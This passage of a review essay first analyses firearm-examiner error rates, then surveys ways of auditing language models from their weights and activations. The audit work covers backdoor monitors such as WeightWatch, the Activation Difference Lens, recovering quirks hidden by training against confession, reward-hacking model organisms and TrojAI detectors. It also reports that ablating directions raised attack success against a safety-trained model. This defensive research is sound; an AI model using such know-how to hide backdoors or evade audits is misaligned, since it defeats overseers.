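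Much of the difference comes from habit and laboratory policy. Some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on microscopic marks alone, because a gun's marks can change with wear, dirt or deliberate damage. Of the 218 examiners in the first Ames study, 45 called all ten of their different-source sets inconclusive and 96 called none inconclusive. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 18% of examiners never made an elimination.

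These habits also distort PCAST's preferred rate, which leaves out inconclusives. Suppose an examiner whose laboratory forbids eliminations correctly declines to match nine different-source pairs, calling them inconclusive, and wrongly matches a tenth. Only the mistake counts, so the false positive rate is 100%. Leaving out inconclusives can also make a method look better than it is. Guyll and colleagues give the example of a technique that identifies one same-source pair in 100 and calls the other 99 inconclusive, which would give it a perfect score for sensitivity.

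Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas recalculated error rates from earlier studies three ways, counting inconclusive answers as correct, as errors or as eliminations. Guyll and colleagues note that the resulting rates varied widely. Counting inconclusive answers as eliminations gives the same false positive rate as counting them as correct, but it makes every inconclusive answer on a same-source pair a missed match.

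Other researchers have proposed judging each inconclusive result separately, by asking a panel of experts whether the marks were good enough for a definite answer. But experts can disagree, and their consensus can be wrong. Monson and colleagues describe one study in which 13 firearms examiners all agreed on only 7 of 20 comparisons. In a palm-print study, examiners made 45 identifications that contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases.

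A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean "no information" will miss evidence that favours the defendant. In the data from Guyll and colleagues, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of same-source pairs and 35.9% of different-source pairs. The ratio of these rates, the likelihood ratio, is 0.18, so an inconclusive answer multiplies the odds that two guns were involved by about 5.6. If one gun and two guns were equally likely beforehand, the chance of two guns rises to about 85%. For the HiPoint pistols, the factor was about 56.

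The 1% is how often examiners identify the wrong gun, and the 35% is how often they fail to rule it out. Both matter to someone whose gun did not fire the shot, so one rate is not enough. A study should publish all the counts so that readers can calculate the rates themselves.

### The same bullets, a second time

The researchers in the FBI study also sent some sets out a second time, either to the same examiner after at least one other mailing or to a different examiner. Dorfman and Valliant (2022) examined the results in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*. The table shows how often the two answers agreed for bullets.

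| | Same examiner twice | Two examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Same-source, all grades separate | 79.0% | 67.8% |
| Different-source, all grades separate | 64.7% | 30.9% |
| Same-source, inconclusives merged | 83.4% | 72.4% |
| Different-source, inconclusives merged | 83.6% | 54.6% |

Merging the three inconclusive grades removes minor disagreements, such as B versus C, but two examiners comparing the same bullets from different guns still disagreed 45% of the time. Laboratory policy explains only part of this. Monson and colleagues report that 7% of examiners worked under a rule against eliminations based on individual marks, so only about 13% of random pairs would include one examiner with such a rule and one without.

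The Ames report on this study took a more favourable view, concluding that repeatability and reproducibility were good because actual agreement was usually higher than expected agreement. It calculated expected agreement for each examiner by assuming that the second answer was unrelated to the first. For example, an examiner who called half of all pairs inconclusive and eliminated the other half, choosing at random, would still agree with himself half the time.

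Dorfman and Valliant rightly object that this is a very low bar. For different-source bullets, average agreement was 63.4%, against an expected 55.8%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the improvement over expected agreement by the largest possible improvement. Here kappa is 7.6 percentage points divided by 44.2, or about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

However, kappa can be too harsh. An examiner who is right on 95% of different-source pairs, and whose mistakes are random, would have actual and expected agreement of 90.5%, and therefore a kappa of zero. The plain percentages in the table are easier to interpret, and they are poor enough to be worrying.

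In 26 of the repeated different-source bullet comparisons, the examiner made a false identification at least once, but made it both times in only two. Most of these mistakes look like lapses that a blind second examination might catch. Marks shared by a batch should mislead an examiner more consistently, though 26 cases are too few to be conclusive.

The report became public in early 2021 and was no longer available by the time of the reanalysis, but lawyers kept introducing it as evidence. The FBI researchers later described this part of the study in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023).

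### Who took part, and what they left unanswered

Khan and Carriquiry show that a study's error rate may not apply to examiners in general, because the participants are volunteers and many of them do not finish. This holds even if the study meets all of PCAST's conditions and inconclusives are correct.

Every black-box study that Khan and Carriquiry knew of had recruited volunteers, usually through professional mailing lists. People who volunteer for a difficult test may well be more confident or conscientious than their colleagues. Khan and Carriquiry report that the FBI study also required participants to belong to AFTE and work for an accredited public laboratory. They looked up 60 firearms experts who had dealt with courts and found that only 38% belonged to AFTE and had a public employer, the two conditions they checked.

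That figure may exaggerate the problem. Monson and colleagues say AFTE membership was not required, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered the question said their laboratory was not accredited. Either way, the participants were volunteers. Monson and colleagues reply that the law requires researchers to get consent from human subjects, which rules out testing people without their knowledge.

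As part of its own quality control, the Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock cases into the normal workload, so its examiners do not know which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 such cases with 570 determinations, none of them unsatisfactory. Examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite true answer, so the high rate of inconclusives is probably not just caution in front of researchers. The absence of errors is reassuring, but it comes from one laboratory and a limited number of comparisons. Even if all 570 had been different-source comparisons, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5%.

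Another problem is that many examiners dropped out, so their answers are missing. In the first Ames study, 284 examiners enrolled and 218 returned results. In the FBI study, by Dorfman and Valliant's count, 250 received packets, 173 returned the first one, and 105 stayed long enough to contribute to the consistency results. Monson and colleagues say some volunteers left before looking at any items, once they saw how much work was involved.

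Dropouts bias the estimated error rate if they would have performed differently from the examiners who stayed. If weaker examiners are more likely to leave, the estimate will be too low. Suppose 90 careful examiners have a false positive rate of 0.5%, ten careless ones have a rate of 10%, and each receives 20 different-source pairs. If everyone answers everything, we expect 29 errors in 2,000 answers, or 1.45%. If the careless examiners answer only half of theirs, we expect 19 errors in 1,900 answers, or 1%, which is almost a third lower even though no examiner has become more accurate.

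Khan and Carriquiry found signs of this pattern in the two black-box studies they examined, where examiners who made more than their share of errors also left more items unanswered. They used fingerprint data to show that the published rates are probably too low, so the size of the effect for firearms is still unknown. The FBI authors' workload explanation could be true of most dropouts and still leave some bias, because examiners who find the comparisons hard will also take longer to do them.

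### Few guns, and uneven test sets

These studies can seem more varied than they are because they include so many comparisons. The 2,178 different-source answers in the first Ames study came from 25 pistols of one model, in at most 125 different pairings. Testing more examiners would make the error rate for those pistols more precise, but it wouldn't measure the error rate for other models, such as Glocks.

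The model of gun affects examiners' results. Guyll and colleagues found that examiners correctly identified 99.3% of same-source pairs from HiPoints, which leave many parallel lines, but only 87.4% from Berettas. Almost all of the difference came from inconclusive decisions. Excluding these, both figures were close to 100%, so a reader who saw only those figures would think the model made no difference.

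Examiners usually answer that researchers choose hard material on purpose. Monson and colleagues suggest that their error rates may be an upper bound for casework. This is plausible for the guns and ammunition, but the bullets in their study came straight from test firing, while casework includes bullets that have hit something. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), Hicklin, Parks and colleagues tested 49 examiners on 3,156 comparisons, some with damaged bullets, which no earlier study had evaluated. NIST published a follow-up report in 2025 because the original article had presented the results without discussing their implications.

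Two examiners who take the same test may get samples of different quality. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (2026) discusses an AFTE report on proficiency tests. One laboratory in the report had bought two copies of a test made with the same guns, and only one copy had bullets with marks clear enough for definite conclusions. A low score could therefore reflect unclear marks rather than an examiner's lack of skill. Law and Morris avoided this problem by making plastic casts of cartridge cases, so that everyone examined almost exactly the same surface. The seventeen examiners who took part still reached different conclusions about the same evidence.

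### Testing a program instead of a person

Computer programs avoid this inconsistency. Most take a microscope's scan of each mark's surface, reduce it to a profile of heights, and score how well two profiles line up. The developers calculate this score for many pairs with known sources and choose a threshold that separates same-source from different-source pairs. They can also calculate a likelihood ratio by comparing how common a given score is among each kind of pair.

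Programs sometimes outperform examiners, but not always. PCAST cites a 2010 study in which examiners did better than a program on toolmarks. Patteet and Champod describe later work by Baiker and colleagues in which a program did better than examiners at comparing screwdriver marks made at different angles. Counting matching lines seems to bring examiners no advantage. In its response to a Maryland court's ruling, AFTE cited two studies in which examiners who count consecutive matching lines did not differ from other examiners in how many false positives they made.

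The error rates of these programs depend heavily on whether the marks being compared were made under similar conditions. In a study of screwdrivers and pliers by Bachrach and colleagues, the error rate was below 0.5% when the angle and the marked material were alike, and as high as 50% when they differed. Baiker's program had an error rate below 1% for marks made at the same angle and between 4% and 30% for marks made at different angles. A developer who tests only under matched conditions will therefore report a low error rate.

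Testing only a small set of tools causes a similar problem. One program that PCAST found encouraging compared 90 cartridge cases from ten consecutively made pistol slides, and the scores for same-gun and different-gun pairs did not overlap. The test included 4,005 pairs of cases but only 45 pairs of different slides, all of one type, so we can't infer much from it about how the same threshold would perform on another maker's pistols.

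To find that out, developers would have to set the threshold using tools from some makers and count the errors on tools from another. The closest example in Patteet and Champod's review is the program, mentioned earlier, that did worse at telling tools apart when they were of a type not used in its development. PCAST blamed slow progress partly on a lack of large, realistic collections of marks, and NIST opened a public database in 2016 to help provide them.

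Patteet and Champod conclude that examiners should use a method as specific as possible to the tool under examination. Examiners can often do this because they have the suspect's tool to inspect. But an auditor who downloads a model without its training data may not know how the developer made it.

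## How much of a model's training can be read from its weights and activations?

An auditor with only a model's weights can often infer a lot about how its developer made it, sometimes from a few summary statistics. This helps when investigating undocumented models, but it also means that an auditing classifier can easily rely on signs of how a model was made instead of detecting the behaviour it is meant to find.

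### Settings, data mixtures and rewritten prompts

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained classifiers to predict those settings from the networks' weights. The classifiers predicted the dataset, the starting values and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) with fairly high accuracy. They failed only on batch size, the number of examples in each training step.

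A linear classifier did almost as well as a deep network when it was given separate statistics for each layer, such as the mean and spread of the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' backdoor detector uses similar statistics. Another classifier needed only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network.

Eilertsen and colleagues found that the method used to train an image network (its starting values and optimiser) was generally easier to recognise than the dataset. This may not hold for fine-tuned language models, because all the adapters for one base model start from the same weights, while each image network started from its own random values.

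*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions in which a developer mixed different types of training data. It creates 15 models between the base model and the fine-tuned model, using the formula (1 − α) × base weights + α × fine-tuned weights. These stand in for the intermediate versions that developers rarely publish. At each step, it takes sample texts of every type, calculates how training on each text would change the weights, and measures how far that change points towards the fine-tuned model. The change should point that way most strongly for the types that made up most of the training data. A small neural network, trained on models with known mixtures, then converts the measurements into proportions.

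WARP's estimates of each text type's share of the training data were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points on BERT, a small and fairly old language model, and 10.4 points on GPT-2. Guessing equal shares gives an error of 15.4 points, so WARP cut the error on GPT-2 by only about a third. The test was also easier than most audits, because each type was one class in a labelled dataset, such as a news topic or a review rating, and the researchers had sample texts from the same source as the training data. WARP reveals only what was in the training data, so an auditor could learn that 30% of a model's training texts were medical without learning whether the model gives good medical advice.

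Developers also often have another model rewrite their training prompts to make them clearer. In *Refinement Provenance Inference*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to infer which prompts had been rewritten, using only output probabilities. They gave the model each prompt with its correct answer and recorded the probability it assigned to each successive piece of the answer, and how much fine-tuning had changed that probability. They trained a classifier on a model they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew which prompts were rewritten, and then applied the classifier to other models.

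The AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier found only 13% to 22% of the rewritten prompts, too few to settle a dispute about any one of them. The signal persisted when a different model rewrote the prompts, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.68, so it probably isn't just one model's writing style. But Yin and colleagues used the same LoRA settings for the model they trained the classifier on and the models they tested it on. A different training setup might weaken the signal further.

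### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan wanted to find backdoors without any examples of the trigger. Their method, WeightWatch, uses the weights to decide what to look for in the activations:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, giving ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base). The method does this for two matrices in each layer, chosen because their outputs feed directly into the model's activations.
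2. Split ΔW into simple parts using singular value decomposition: ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to the output. The number σ is the strength of that part, and the parts run from strongest to weakest.
3. Keep the 20 strongest output patterns from each matrix. These are the directions to monitor, 40 per layer.
4. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any activation, which measures how closely the two point the same way. Flag a later input if it falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

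The last step limits false alarms. If the monitor has processed n − 1 harmless inputs and the next one is also harmless, any of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction, and the same is true of the lowest. The new input therefore sets a record high or a record low, each with probability 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. In practice the rate should fall faster, because one unusual input will often set several records at once.

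The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged answers to prompts that contained a backdoor trigger or concerned a subject the developer had trained the model to forget. The false positive rates are for ordinary conversations.

| Models | Answers flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, five trigger types | 67% to 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 56% to 99% | about 1% |
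| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Detection was 100% for four of the five LoRA triggers. The fifth used trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations, so Zhong and Raghunathan think the recorded ranges had already widened to include them. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with different words.

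Another test compared WeightWatch with BEAT, a detector that does not use the weights, on five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning. At a false positive rate of 2%, WeightWatch detected at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts for every model, while BEAT detected between 0% and 17%. BEAT's developers had reported better results, but they measured false positives on 100 short, harmless prompts. This test used more varied conversations, including attempts to get around safety training, which are harder to distinguish from a planted trigger.

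A flag from WeightWatch means that an input strongly activates something that fine-tuning changed. In one backdoored model, a single direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. An auditor would still have to read the model's answers to learn what the trigger does. The method also cannot find a backdoor if nobody uses the trigger during monitoring.

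When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to ordinary chat models, they mostly learned about the training data. The word "Midjourney", an image generator, appeared in 1.6% of the most extreme conversations for OLMo and 0.5% of those for Llama, drawn from the same pool of conversations. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so the researchers could trace this to a collection of user chats that included requests for image prompts. The finding doesn't suggest that OLMo behaves badly.

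Changing the activations is a better test of behaviour, and it showed that the chosen directions helped control what the models did. Removing the part of the activations along those directions restored about 77% of one model's original performance on a test of hazardous biology, a subject its developers had trained it to forget. In the model trained to block harmful content, combining this intervention with a short addition to the prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82.1%.

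A high detection rate did not guarantee that the intervention would work. WeightWatch flagged 91% of the Harry Potter model's answers about Harry Potter, yet that model was the most resistant to the intervention. The biology model had the lowest detection rate, 36%, but responded well.

### Averaging the change over unrelated text

WeightWatch needs conversations in which the behaviour comes up. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that an auditor using a method called the Activation Difference Lens can often learn what a model was fine-tuned on, even from unrelated text.

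The researchers ran 10,000 texts from a general web corpus through the base model and the fine-tuned model. At a layer halfway through the network, they subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They then averaged the differences at each position over all 10,000 texts. Fine-tuning may change the activations differently for a text about football than for one about tax, but averaging largely cancels those effects and leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning adds whatever the subject.

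They translated this shift into words with a technique called Patchscope. It gives the model a prompt that repeats a few words in the form "word → same word", then replaces the activation at the end of the prompt with a scaled copy of the shift. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever the inserted activation represents, so its most probable next words describe the shift. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the 20 most probable words were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

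They also steered the model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations at every position while it answered 20 ordinary requests. They chose the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. When they asked the steered finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. The steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than unsteered answers did.

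Finally, they gave the decoded words and the steered answers to an investigating agent, a language model that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model was given the right answer and graded the agent's description from 1 to 5.

The test covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six had learned to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

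| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded words and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Decoded words and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did much better with the activation differences and no prompts than with 50 prompts and no activation differences. Minder and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different agent and different graders and found the same advantage.

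The 91% is mainly evidence that the agent could identify the subject of the training data. For the false-fact models, naming the core topic was enough for a grade of 2. For the models trained on harmful advice, the agent needed only to name the topic or recognise that the advice was bad. An auditor who learns that a developer trained a model on baking documents still has to find out whether the model recommends the wrong oven temperature.

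The cat model is an exception. Its training data consisted of numbers, but the decoded words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", and the agent identified the model's preference for cats without sending it a prompt. The words could not have come from the subject of the data, so they must reflect something the model learned. The test included only one model of this sort, so we can't tell how often this would work.

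### Why narrow training leaves such a strong trace

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict the documents slightly better by always favouring baking, even at the start of a text. This bias would improve its predictions on the fine-tuning data but worsen them on all other text.

The researchers tested this idea by removing the shift. While the fine-tuned model processed a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along the shift with the corresponding part from the base model. The new activation is P × base + (1 − P) × fine-tuned, where P is the projection onto the shift's direction. This made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. On general web text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as expected if the shift reflects overfitting. Gemma became slightly worse on web text, but it also did so when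 the researchers replaced unrelated directions, so its result is weak evidence either way. Replacing unrelated directions otherwise had almost no effect.

The researchers tested whether less uniform training data would weaken the trace by adding different amounts of general web text to a fixed set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents about false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened it substantially. With 40,000, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, the steered answers were about as close to the fine-tuning data as unsteered ones.

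Mixing also made the false facts harder to learn. This effect was largest in the smallest Llama model, where the trace disappeared almost at once, and considerably smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. So mixing can remove much of the trace from a model that still learns much of the false material. An auditor who relied on the trace would be most likely to miss those models.

The trace is also specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or nothing when they applied the method to the changes made by ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and they found a weaker trace in models adapted to a broad field. But the agent did about as well as before when they compared a narrowly trained model with the original base model, even though the difference then included chat training. The small, uniform dataset at the end of training had outweighed the much broader training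 before it.

Researchers usually make model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, so a detector built from them can learn to recognise a constant shift towards one subject. A model that picked up the same behaviour during broad training might not have that shift, and the detector could miss it.

### Keeping only the strongest part of the change

Some models, including all 56 in AuditBench, go through one round of training that implants a behaviour and another that teaches them not to admit to it. Researchers have tried to undo the second round by reducing each matrix in the adapter to rank 1, which keeps only its strongest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They had noticed that one component often dominated the rest, and they hoped it contained the implanted behaviour while the weaker ones contained the training against confession.

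Each trimmed model answered 15 questions inviting it to describe its own quirks, and an investigating agent was given the answers and ten guesses at the behaviour the model had learned. The agent succeeded 85% to 98% of the time when models had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% of the time when they had learned it from example conversations, which was no real improvement on existing methods.

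Part of the reason may be that there was less to recover. Before the training against confession, 59% of attempts to get a confession worked on the document-trained models and 10.5% on the others. Trimming can at best return a model to that earlier state. The change was also more often concentrated in a single part of the adapter in the document-trained models. A method that depends on this concentration will work better for some training recipes than for others, even if the behaviour is the same.

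The successes are evidence that the strongest part contains a description of the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it contains the behaviour itself, because the training documents described the behaviour explicitly and a model could repeat that description without acting on it. To test for the behaviour itself, an auditor would need to run the full model in a situation where the behaviour should appear.

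Trimming each matrix to rank 1 also suits models with a single quirk. The researchers tried it on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit 52 errors in scoring systems. The agent identified none of the 52 errors when the researchers kept one part of each matrix, and three when they kept two or three parts. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know how many parts to keep.

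### When a trace of the data is good evidence of the behaviour

A trace of risky financial advice in a model's activations is a reason to be suspicious, but how suspicious depends on what else leaves that trace. Suppose 20 of 1,000 developers train models to give such advice, and 18 succeed. Another 60 use similar texts to train models to warn people against it. A method that perfectly detects the subject of the training texts would flag all 80 models, of which 18 (22.5%) give risky advice. If only two developers trained models to give warnings, the trace would be just as clear, but 18 of the 22 flagged models (82%) would give risky advice.

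A data trace is good evidence of a behaviour when training on such data usually produces the behaviour and harmless models rarely have the same trace. Specific traces are better evidence, so steered text that urges people to take bigger risks is more informative than the word "stocks". Later training can weaken the connection between trace and behaviour, because a developer may correct the behaviour without removing every sign of the data that caused it. The surest check is to ask the unmodified model for financial advice.

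Researchers can also train a classifier directly on measured behaviour. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) does this with adapters for a small Llama model, labelling each adapter with its actual score on a set of school science questions. Two adapter files can contain different matrices and still change the model identically, because the change depends only on the product of the adapter's two matrices, B and A, and for any invertible matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product. Before training the classifier, *W2T* removes this ambiguity by taking the singular value decomposition of the product.

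Their network predicted the scores of new adapters from the weights alone to within about 0.3 percentage points on average, with a correlation of 0.99. It was much worse at predicting attributes of the training data, so behaviour can be easier to read from weights than data is. The AUC was 0.61 for emotions in online comments and 0.74 for the features of birds in photographs, although it reached 0.90 for facial features.

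However, the new adapters came from the same collection as the ones used for training. If scores in that collection depended mainly on a setting such as the length of training, the network could have predicted them from traces of that setting. There is also some evidence that the network learned to recognise what adapters were trained for, even though its labels recorded only performance. Han and colleagues took the network trained to predict science scores and, without training it further, used it to find adapters made for the same task in a mixed pool. It averaged 65.7% on a ranking measure where 100% is perfect, compared with 35.7% for a direct comparison of the weights, although it did worse than the direct comparison on mathematics.

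## Do detectors still work when the behaviour was trained in another way?

A detector that tracks a behaviour should recognise it in a model that learned it through an unfamiliar training method. Several detectors with perfect or nearly perfect scores have done much worse on unfamiliar models. They may have relied on the training recipe, but the new models may also have a different task or architecture, or may not show the behaviour at all.

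### Adapters made by training and by steering

Paul tested a detector across methods using 38 adapters for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and fixed the main hypotheses before making them.

| Group | Method | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | SFT on preferred answers | 10 |
| Reversed harmlessness | DPO | 8 |
| Reversed helpfulness | DPO | 6 |
| Weakened refusal | Activation steering | 6 |
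| Flattery | Activation steering | 4 |
| Left over from a pilot study | DPO | 4 |

Activation steering normally adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. Paul instead wrote this pattern directly into the matrices of adapters, at a chosen strength. The pattern was the measured difference in activations between two contrasting conditions.

Each adapter changes two matrices in each of the model's 28 layers. For each of these 56 updates, Paul calculated three kinds of feature:

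- Size, such as the overall magnitude of the update and the strength of its strongest components.
- Shape, meaning how evenly the change is spread over its components. One such measure, stable rank, divides the sum of the squared strengths by the square of the largest. It is 1 if a single component makes up the whole update and 8, the maximum for these adapters, if eight components are equally strong.
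- Direction, meaning how closely the strongest output patterns point the same way as those of an average healthy adapter.

A logistic regression trained on 23 adapters to tell healthy ones from all others made no mistakes on 11 more, though that is too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Similar classifiers separated every pair of the healthy, reversed-harmlessness, reversed-helpfulness and weakened-refusal groups with an AUC of 1.00. Paul then trained a classifier on only healthy and DPO adapters and tested it on the steered ones, where the AUC was 0.00 for both weakened refusal and flattery.

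In this design, every healthy adapter was trained with SFT and every drifted one with DPO, so the classifier may have learned only to recognise DPO. The features make this more likely. Direction features carried ten times as much weight as shape features and 30 times as much as size features, and they measure resemblance to the average healthy adapter, which is also the average SFT adapter. The classifier might therefore label a harmless DPO adapter as drifted. Paul could have checked this by training some adapters with DPO without reversing the preferences, but none of the 38 was trained that way.

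The comparison between the two DPO groups controls for the training method, but its AUC of 1.00 came from only five test adapters, three in one group and two in the other. The AUC was 0.83 using features from only one type of matrix and 0.50 using only the other. Paul suggests that one type shows that something changed and the other shows what. But the five adapters form only six pairs across the two groups, so the difference between 0.83 and 1.00 is whether a single pair is ranked correctly.

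Principal component analysis provides better evidence, because it finds the directions along which the data varies most without using the labels. Among the DPO adapters, the main direction accounted for 20.6% of the variation, separated the two groups perfectly, and had almost no correlation with the length of training. However, each DPO run used only 200 training examples, so the direction might just separate two particular sets of conversations rather than reflect the broader objective.

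### False alarms and broken adapters

The reversed-helpfulness adapters complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than healthy ones. The rise was 0.041, well short of the 0.10 threshold that Paul had set in advance for a meaningful rise in the harmlessness group. It did not clearly grow with longer training. When GPT-4o judged a sample of the answers, the rise was 0.028. Yet the detector scored DPO adapters near 0.999 and healthy ones near 0.001.

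Paul reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between the detector's scores and harmful compliance across 24 adapters. This is weaker support for the detector than it seems, because the correlation comes mainly from the gap between the healthy and DPO groups. Every group with clearly raised compliance was trained with DPO, so a detector that recognised only DPO could produce a similar correlation.

The AUC of 0.00 is harder to interpret because the steered adapters did not work. At every strength Paul tried, the model's language collapsed into repeated fragments. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, marked 99.4% of this output as unsafe, but GPT-4o found nothing harmful in any of 300 responses. Because the models could not write a sentence, there was probably no harmful behaviour for the detector to miss. Paul acknowledges this problem and says it is unknown whether a working alternative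 to DPO would give the same result.

There is also some doubt about what the 0.00 compares. Paul says it means that every steered adapter scored lower than every DPO adapter. On that description, both groups are abnormal, and the steered adapters could still have scored higher than healthy ones. For example, if healthy adapters scored 0.001, steered ones 0.6 and DPO ones 0.999, the AUC between steered and DPO adapters would be 0, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch both abnormal groups. Paul nevertheless concludes that the detector would pass steered adapters as safe.

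The result does show that the scores depend on how someone made the adapter. DPO spreads its changes over many components, while Paul's steering put nearly all of the change into one. A classifier with steered adapters in its training set could tell them from healthy ones, so the difference was detectable in the weights. Paul recommends a separate detector for each known training method, plus a general alarm for unfamiliar ones. The separate detectors would help against attackers who use known methods, but the general alarm would have to handle the hardest cases, and Paul did not test one.

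### Moving detectors between rounds of a competition

A much larger set of tests comes from TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. In each round, NIST trained models, many with a planted backdoor, and teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how detectors from three image-classification rounds performed when NIST ran them on models from the other rounds.

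The task was broadly the same in all three rounds, but the models changed. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the round 3 test set as 288 models that classify invented traffic signs, half of them poisoned. The main change from round 2 was adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on images altered to fool it. Round 4 models could contain up to two triggers. The table shows how the more successful teams did.

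| Team | Detectors built for | On round 2 models | On round 3 models | On round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue and Rutgers | Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Poor |
| Purdue and Rutgers | Round 3 | Several good | Good | Poor |
| Purdue and Rutgers | Round 4 | Some good | Some fair | Good |
| SRI | Round 2 | Good | Slightly useful | Slightly useful |
| SRI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
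| ARM and UC San Diego | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |

The decline from round 2 to round 3 is fairly good evidence that a change in training can make a detector fail, because the task stayed the same. The decline from round 3 to round 2 is more ambiguous, because clean models without adversarial training more often have naturally occurring triggers, which can cause false alarms.

These detectors probably did not make the mistake that Paul's design allows. NIST applied adversarial training to clean and poisoned models alike, so a detector could not have scored well in round 3 by recognising that training. More likely, the detectors found some trace of the backdoor, but it looked different, or was stronger or weaker, after another kind of training.

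NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, so a poor score could mean either that the trace was lost or that its strength changed. For example, a detector that gives every clean model a score of 0.01 and every poisoned model 0.1 ranks them perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But its cross-entropy is 1.16, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every model 0.5. An auditor could repair this detector by adjusting its scores with a few known models from the new round, but adjustment would not help if the trace had disappeared.

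Reese and colleagues also compared each round 4 detector's results on its training models, the test models and a third set that had been held back. Some early submissions overfitted, doing very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets, but the teams were able to reduce this. Their detectors did not do much better on the test set than on the held-back set, so the teams had probably not tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions. But the held-back models came from the same round, so this check did not show that a detector would work on models from another round.

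The Purdue and Rutgers detectors became more general with each round, as the team saw more kinds of model, so collecting varied training examples may help. But Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfit to the characteristics of a round, and that moving to a new domain, such as from images to text, took a lot of extra work.

### One weight classifier, six rounds

TrojAI also tested a simple detector that uses only a model's weights. It puts all the weights in one long list, selects the most informative ones and fits a logistic regression to separate clean from poisoned models. The standard version first subtracts the weights of a reference model, as an auditor would subtract those of a base model. The researchers trained a new version for each round, and the table shows its AUC beside the best result from any other method.

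| Round | Task | Training models | Architectures | Weight classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Steering an agent around lava | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
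| 16 | The same, in randomised surroundings | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Round 16 repeated the lava task of round 14. In round 13, the classifier scored 0.52, which is close to guessing, and six variants of it did no better than 0.56. The classifier had trained on models from the same round, so it failed to learn a useful rule rather than failing to transfer one.

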